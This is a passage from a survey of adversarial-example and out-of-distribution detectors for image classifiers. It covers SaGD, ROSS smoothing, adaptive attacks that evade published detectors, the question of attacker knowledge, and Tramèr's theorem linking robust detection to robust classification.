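| Detector | No attack | PGD | Average of no attack and five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
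| Mahalanobis, standard training | 82.5% | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| ATD | 72.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% |
| SaGD | 77.5% | 71.3% | 72.3% |

SaGD lost about 6 percentage points under PGD, while the Mahalanobis detector lost more than 57. The average AUROC was 94.8% for SaGD and 87.4% for ATD. But with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, SaGD detected only about 50% of the OOD images on average.

Most of the gain came from training on attacked images. Removing that step cut the average detection rate from 72.3% to 26.7%, while removing the special optimiser cut it only to 67.7%. Training on PGD attacks instead of Jitter attacks gave an average of only 21.4%.

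Li and colleagues took their attacks from a standard software library and do not describe one that targets the neighbour distance. They tried the stronger AutoAttack, and SaGD still detected 67.8% of the OOD images. These results show that the score can still detect OOD images after changes meant to fool a classifier. It would be a harder test if an attacker minimised an OOD image's distance to the training images to get it accepted.

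### Smoothing an existing score

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, wanted OOD scores that hold under attack without retraining the network. Their method, ROSS, starts from any existing score that is high for ordinary images. It adds random noise to the input 25 times, scores each noisy copy, and computes the median score m and the typical deviation from it, s. The final score is

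min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/s)

where t is a level that 95% of ordinary images exceed and λ is 0.05. Suppose t is 0.6 and an image has a median of 0.9. If its scores barely vary, with s = 0.01, the final score is 0.6 + 0.3 · 6 = 2.4. If they vary more, with s = 0.1, it is 0.6 + 0.3 · 1.5 = 1.05. An image with a median below 0.6 gets no bonus for stability.

The attacks in this test did target the OOD decision. One altered ordinary images to lower their scores, and the other altered OOD images to raise them. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets. The fDBD score estimates the distance to the class boundaries.

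| Score | Lowering, 4/255 | Raising, 4/255 | Lowering, 8/255 | Raising, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.7% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| Softmax confidence with ROSS | 69.7% | 70.0% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| fDBD | 58.9% | 43.5% | 35.5% | 17.9% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 74.3% | 74.6% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

ROSS prevented the ranking from reversing, and it worked about equally well against both attacks. At 8/255, though, even the best version did little better than guessing.

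This protection worsens detection on unattacked images. With GEN, another base score, a small amount of noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% on unattacked images and 18.9% under the 8/255 attack that raises scores. The larger amount used in the main tests gave 84.7% and 54.3%. Even more noise lowered both figures.

The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the original score, without the noise or the stability bonus. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the full ROSS score, using five noisy copies, but this attack was weaker than the simpler one by about 3 percentage points of AUROC. As with earlier detectors, one failed adaptive attack is limited evidence of robustness.

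ROSS also tests whether unstable scores are a general sign of abnormality. Stoica and colleagues expected OOD images to have less stable scores than ordinary ones. With the GEN score, instability alone had an average AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, but 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, where the ordinary images usually had the less stable scores. Because the relationship reverses between datasets, instability cannot define OOD inputs in general, let alone both OOD and adversarial inputs.

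### Systems that only need to abstain

Defenders of joint detection can reply that many systems do not need to identify why an input is abnormal. If a system can only answer or hand the image to a person, an adversarial image and an unfamiliar object lead to the same action. Karunanayake and colleagues add that one mechanism takes fewer resources to run and is easier to maintain than two, and that, by a long-standing principle of security design, the simplest mechanisms are the easiest to secure.

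On this view, the shared property is that the classifier's answer is unusable. *GIT* (2023), which presents a detector for misclassified, adversarial and OOD inputs, tests it by grouping adversarial images that fool the classifier with the classifier's other mistakes, and those that don't with the correctly classified images. The tests therefore don't penalize a detector for accepting an altered image of a cat that the classifier still labels as a cat.

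The reply works best where refusing to classify an input does little harm. A clinic can send a suspicious scan to a radiologist and lose a few minutes. A self-driving car that refuses to classify an altered stop sign still has a problem, and an attacker who cannot force a wrong label may settle for a refusal. The car needs the correct label, which a detector cannot supply.

A system can respond to adversarial and OOD inputs in the same way without using the same score to detect both. JTLA already uses a different score for each, and a system could refuse an input whenever either score passes its threshold. If each threshold flags 2.5% of ordinary images, the two together flag at most 5%. The defender loses a little sensitivity to each kind of input, but can choose the score that detects each kind best.

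## How good a detector can be against an informed attacker

Several detectors withstood an adaptive attack by their designers but then failed against a better one. When an attack rarely succeeds, there may be few evasive images to find, or the attack may be bad at finding them. Researchers have therefore worked out what makes an adaptive attack strong. A theorem also links detection to classification without relying on any particular attack.

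### Two conditions at once

Attacking a classifier alone is a fairly simple search in which the attacker limits how far each pixel may move and increases the classifier's error within that limit. With a detector, the altered image must get a wrong label and also keep its detector score below the threshold. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this is harder. The attack can easily enforce the pixel limit by pulling back any pixel that moves too far. But the label and the score both depend on complicated functions of the whole image, and there is no similar way to pull an image back into the set that the detector accepts.

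Attackers usually merge the two goals into one objective:

minimise L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

Here L is below zero once the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, g is below zero once the detector accepts the image, and λ is the weight on the detector. Suppose λ is 1 and the search compares two images. The first has L = 1 and g = −5, so the detector accepts it easily but the classifier does not give the label the attacker wants. The second has L = −0.5 and g = −0.5, so it fools both. The totals are −4 and −1, and the search picks the first image because its total is lower, even though that image is useless to the attacker. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", because the attack uses some of the limited pixel change it is allowed on a condition it has already met.

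A different λ would fix this example, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance, and a value that works at the end of the search may not work at the start. Borji's attack on a Mahalanobis detector succeeded every time with a weight of 0.001 but only 16% of the time with a weight of 0.1. A tester who tried only the larger weight would have thought the detector fairly robust.

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid the waste. Selective gradient descent works on one condition at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient until the label is the one the attacker wants, and the detector's gradient whenever the label is already right. Orthogonal projected gradient descent also removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. If a is the direction that helps with the classifier and b the direction that helps with the detector, the step for the classifier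 is

a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6), so the two goals largely conflict. A full step along a would undo 0.8 units of progress on the detector. The formula instead gives (0.36, 0.48), which makes 0.36 units of progress on the classifier and, for a small step, barely changes the detector's score.

They attacked four published detectors that no one had yet broken, using both methods on three of them and only orthogonal descent on SPAM, which is slow to run. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepted it, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images. The table shows the attack success rate for each detector, using the better method where both were tried. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.031 is about 8/255.

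| Detector | What it looks for | Designers' test | Re-test, up to 0.01 per pixel | Re-test, up to 0.031 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of patterns planted during training to lure attackers | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual features in the classifier's later layers | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
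| SPAM | Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

With the larger pixel limit, most attempts succeeded even when the threshold flagged half of all ordinary images. The SPAM result is weaker evidence about the original detector, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced its final stage with a small neural network.

The attack method also mattered. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller limit, selective descent succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal descent only 37%. Testing with orthogonal descent alone would therefore have made the detector look much better than it was.

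### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Twelve of the 13 teams replied and confirmed that the new results were accurate.

One of their main requirements is that the attacker's objective be consistent, meaning that improving it always brings the attack closer to success. Yin and colleagues at first tested their detector with an attack that didn't meet this requirement. The detector has a separate network for each class, trained to accept genuine members of that class and reject altered images of other classes. If the classifier labels an image "gibbon", only the gibbon network decides whether to accept it. The attack first changed the label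 and then raised the score of whichever wrong-class network was already most confident. That could be the dog network, whose score doesn't affect whether an image labeled "gibbon" is accepted.

Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at the start, raised only that class's score, and repeated the attack for every wrong class. At a false positive rate of 5%, this lowered the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. The accuracy of a second version, which classifies with the class networks themselves, fell from 55% to 37%. They doubted that a better attack would lower these figures much further, partly because doubling the number of steps and adding restarts changed them by only 1 percentage point.

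An attacker should also aim for ordinary values of whatever the detector measures. Odds, one of the detectors in the JTLA comparison, flags an image if added noise shifts the logits too much in favour of another class. Its score is high for images close to a class boundary, because noise easily changes their label, and for images classified with unusually high confidence, because noise reduces that confidence. Carlini-Wagner produces the first kind of image and PGD the second, so Odds catches both. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4% for changes of up to 8/255.

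Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the Odds detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of Odds that used ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because using more checks requires looser thresholds to keep the same overall false positive rate. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

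Another detector, from Hu and colleagues, rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's output too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to reduce the sum of four terms, but a search is unlikely to reduce all four at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial image and moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

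They recommend keeping an attack as simple as possible, so that the tester can find out why if it fails. They also warn against using any attack as a template, since someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop it. An attack that worked on an earlier detector is therefore only a first check on a new one. They do not think an automated tool can replace this work. AutoAttack, the standard set of automated attacks, cannot run directly on many detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues give the same warning about their own method.

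Defenders can also train the detector on adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a contest in which the attacker alters images to increase the detector's error and the defender adjusts the detector to reduce it. The detector from Yin and colleagues was also trained on attacked images, which may be why it kept some of its accuracy. But this training depends on a strong attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences trained on weak attacks were less robust than models given only ordinary adversarial training.

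### Whether an attacker would know the detector

All of these tests give the attacker complete knowledge of the detector. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that this is often unrealistic. They accept that an attacker may know the classifier, because the best designs are widely known and an attacker can learn more by sending it images and recording the labels. But they argue that a security-conscious operator would keep its detector secret, and that there are many possible designs. In their view, an attacker who knew everything would need help from an insider, so the operator should use access controls and staff monitoring as well as a detector.

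They also suggest ways to keep even a partly informed attacker uncertain about the detector. The system can hide its rejections so that nobody can learn how the detector behaves by sending it images. It can also pick one of several detectors at random for each input.

Miller and colleagues prefer to test with an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. They tested the detector from *When Not to Classify* this way, using Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. At most, about 13% of the attacks changed the label and escaped detection, compared with about 25% for a fully informed attacker. Attacks succeeded most often when the changes to the image were moderate in size, because larger changes were easier to detect. Making an attacked image took 0.72 seconds on average, more than 600 times as long as checking one. That time would slow a large-scale attack but wouldn't matter to someone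 who needs a single image.

The objection is reasonable if the detector really is secret, but most of the evidence is against relying on secrecy. Miller and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown that a substitute detector built by the attacker would closely match the real one. Carlini and Wagner had already found, however, that most adversarial digits made to fool one detector also fooled another of the same design, and Borji later found the same for Mahalanobis detectors. The attacker in Yao and colleagues' tests did not even know the type of detector, though the attack was much less effective on CIFAR-10 than on medical images.

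Some attacks succeed without any knowledge of the detector, as Athalye and colleagues' attack on LID did. Tramèr and colleagues had a similar result with a classifier that is built from generative models and rejects images with unusual class probabilities. When they attacked the classifier alone, the detector caught only 20% of the attacked MNIST digits and 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

In most of their tests, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, still assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector, though they add one fully informed attack. They also point out that the earlier detector had not been tested against high-confidence attacks. The 13% may therefore be too low even for an uninformed attacker, who can choose a high-confidence attack without knowing that a detector exists.

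Hiding rejections is also difficult in practice. Miller and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should pull over when it detects an attack and that a clinic should scan the patient again. Either response could reveal the detector's decision to someone watching. Choosing detectors at random makes attacks harder, but an attacker who can send several images needs only one to get past the detector chosen for it.

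A test against an uninformed attacker measures how well a detector works while it stays secret and the attacker happens to use a familiar method, whereas a test against a fully informed attacker measures how much protection would remain if the detector's details became known.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, use it to build a robust classifier. The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. Let x be an ordinary image whose correct label is y. The system is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

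- It accepts x and labels it y.
- It either rejects or labels as y every image within distance ε of x.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Distance can mean the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean distance, or any other measure that obeys the triangle inequality, under which the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

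Suppose the system is robust on x at ε = 8/255, and an attacker changes each pixel value of x by up to half as much, 4/255. Call the altered image x̂. The new classifier, which never rejects anything, works as follows:

1. Give x̂ to the system. If the system returns a label, use it.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use that image's label.

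If the system accepts x̂ at the first step, the label must be correct, because x̂ is within 8/255 of x.

If the system rejects x̂, the search at the second step always finds an accepted image, because the original image x is within 4/255 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different accepted image, x′, first. But x′ is within 4/255 of x̂, and x̂ is within 4/255 of x, so x′ is at most 8/255 from x. The system must therefore label x′ correctly, since it accepts x′. In every case, the new classifier returns y.

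The argument applies to each image separately, so if the system is robust at 8/255 on 90% of ordinary images, the new classifier is correct on at least 90% of them under any attack within 4/255. Error-correcting codes involve a similar halving of distance. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier robust at 4/255, one can build a detector robust at 8/255 by rejecting any input for which the classifier gives a different label to some image within 4/255. An ordinary image passes this check because the classifier gives the same label to every image that close to it. If an attacker changes the image by up to 8/255, the midpoint between the original and the altered image is within 4/255 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust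 at that distance from the original. The detector accepts the altered image only if its label matches the midpoint's, so any altered image it accepts is labeled correctly.

### A plausibility check

Nobody can carry out the full search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and each can take up to nine values within 4/255 of its current one. That gives up to 9^3072, or about 10^2931, images to check. A gradient-based search would be much faster but could miss the images that the system accepts.

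Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a detector's results are plausible. If they imply a classifier far more robust than any known, either the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or they tested the detector with attacks that were too weak. The theorem does not provide a practical classifier or prove that robust detection is impossible.

This reasoning assumes that an unlimited search would not make robust classification much easier. Tramèr argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of data, which the search would not fix. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does much worse on attacked versions of new images. Earlier researchers had proved that robustness requires more data for one artificial problem, regardless of computing power. Extra computation does help on other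 artificial problems, so the assumption is a judgement about natural images and not part of the proof.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For most of them, this meant estimating the share of images on which the system was robust by subtracting the classifier's error on ordinary images, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks it missed from 100%. For JTLA on CIFAR-10, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which leaves 56%. Some images may be counted in more than one of these rates, so the true figure could be higher.

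Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best known at the time, in most cases by a wide margin. Several of the 12 use the classifier's internal features:

| Detector | Images | Size of attack (ε) | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST | Euclidean, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
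| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | Per pixel, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| JTLA | MNIST | Euclidean, 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
| Detector from *When Not to Classify* | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |

The JTLA result on MNIST cannot hold against every attack. A distance of 8.9 is greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore often turn one digit into a genuine example of another, and any usable detector has to accept genuine digits.

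Lee and colleagues did not state the pixel scale, so the size of the attack on the Mahalanobis detector is uncertain. However, the best classifier reached only 79% at 4/255, so an implied 81% would have exceeded the state of the art if the attack size was 8/255 or more.

Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against oblivious attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. The check shows how implausible the results are as claims about every attack of that size, though the original measurements could still be correct. Not all of the designers made such a claim, and Ma and colleagues said they did not intend LID as a defence.

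Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector can withstand an informed attacker. Odds was one of the two detectors that passed, because it implied an accuracy of 66%, below the 79% that the best classifier reached. But the attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced Odds' detection rate to zero.

Results with a mathematical guarantee are a better test of the factor of two, because no later attack can overturn them. In Tramèr's comparison, the best guaranteed detector was robust at 8/255 on 37% of CIFAR-10 images, and a guaranteed classifier was robust at 4/255 on 39%. The figures were 32% for detection at 16/255 and 33% for classification at 8/255.

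### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the Mahalanobis result plausible as a claim about every attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, 98 of the models had an average accuracy of 53.4% under AutoAttack, and the best had 75.3%. RobustBench also records a stronger attack that reduces the best model's accuracy to 73.1%, which puts another model first with 73.7%. That model's training included 300 million synthetic images.

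The Mahalanobis detector implied an accuracy of at least 81% at 10/255. That limit allows every attack that 8/255 does, so a model cannot be more accurate at 10/255 than at 8/255, and none of the listed models would reach 81%. The Euclidean results are harder to compare because the leaderboard tests CIFAR-10 models only up to a distance of 0.5, where 20 models averaged 76.4%. The detector from *When Not to Classify* implied about the same accuracy at 1.45, nearly three times as far.

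The reverse construction indicates how good a detector could be with present methods. If the leading model's 73.7% holds up against future attacks, the resulting detector would be robust at 16/255 on at least 73.7% of ordinary images. It might wrongly reject or mislabel the other 26.3% even without an attack. Nobody could run this detector exactly, because it needs the same kind of search.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 group were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on these images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. If every robust classifier must lose accuracy this way, a robust detector must also mislabel or wrongly reject more unaltered images, because the classifier built from it makes no more errors on them than the detector's mislabellings and wrong rejections combined.

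### Inputs the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies only to attacks measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for attacks confined to a patch, the number of adjacent pixels changed, does not obey it, so the theorem does not cover patch attacks measured this way.

It also does not apply to natural OOD inputs, because the proof starts from an ordinary image with a correct label and considers only small changes to it. A house number shown to an animal classifier has no correct label, even if an attacker has altered it to look ordinary. A detector could therefore catch nearly every unaltered OOD image without implying any advance in robust classification.
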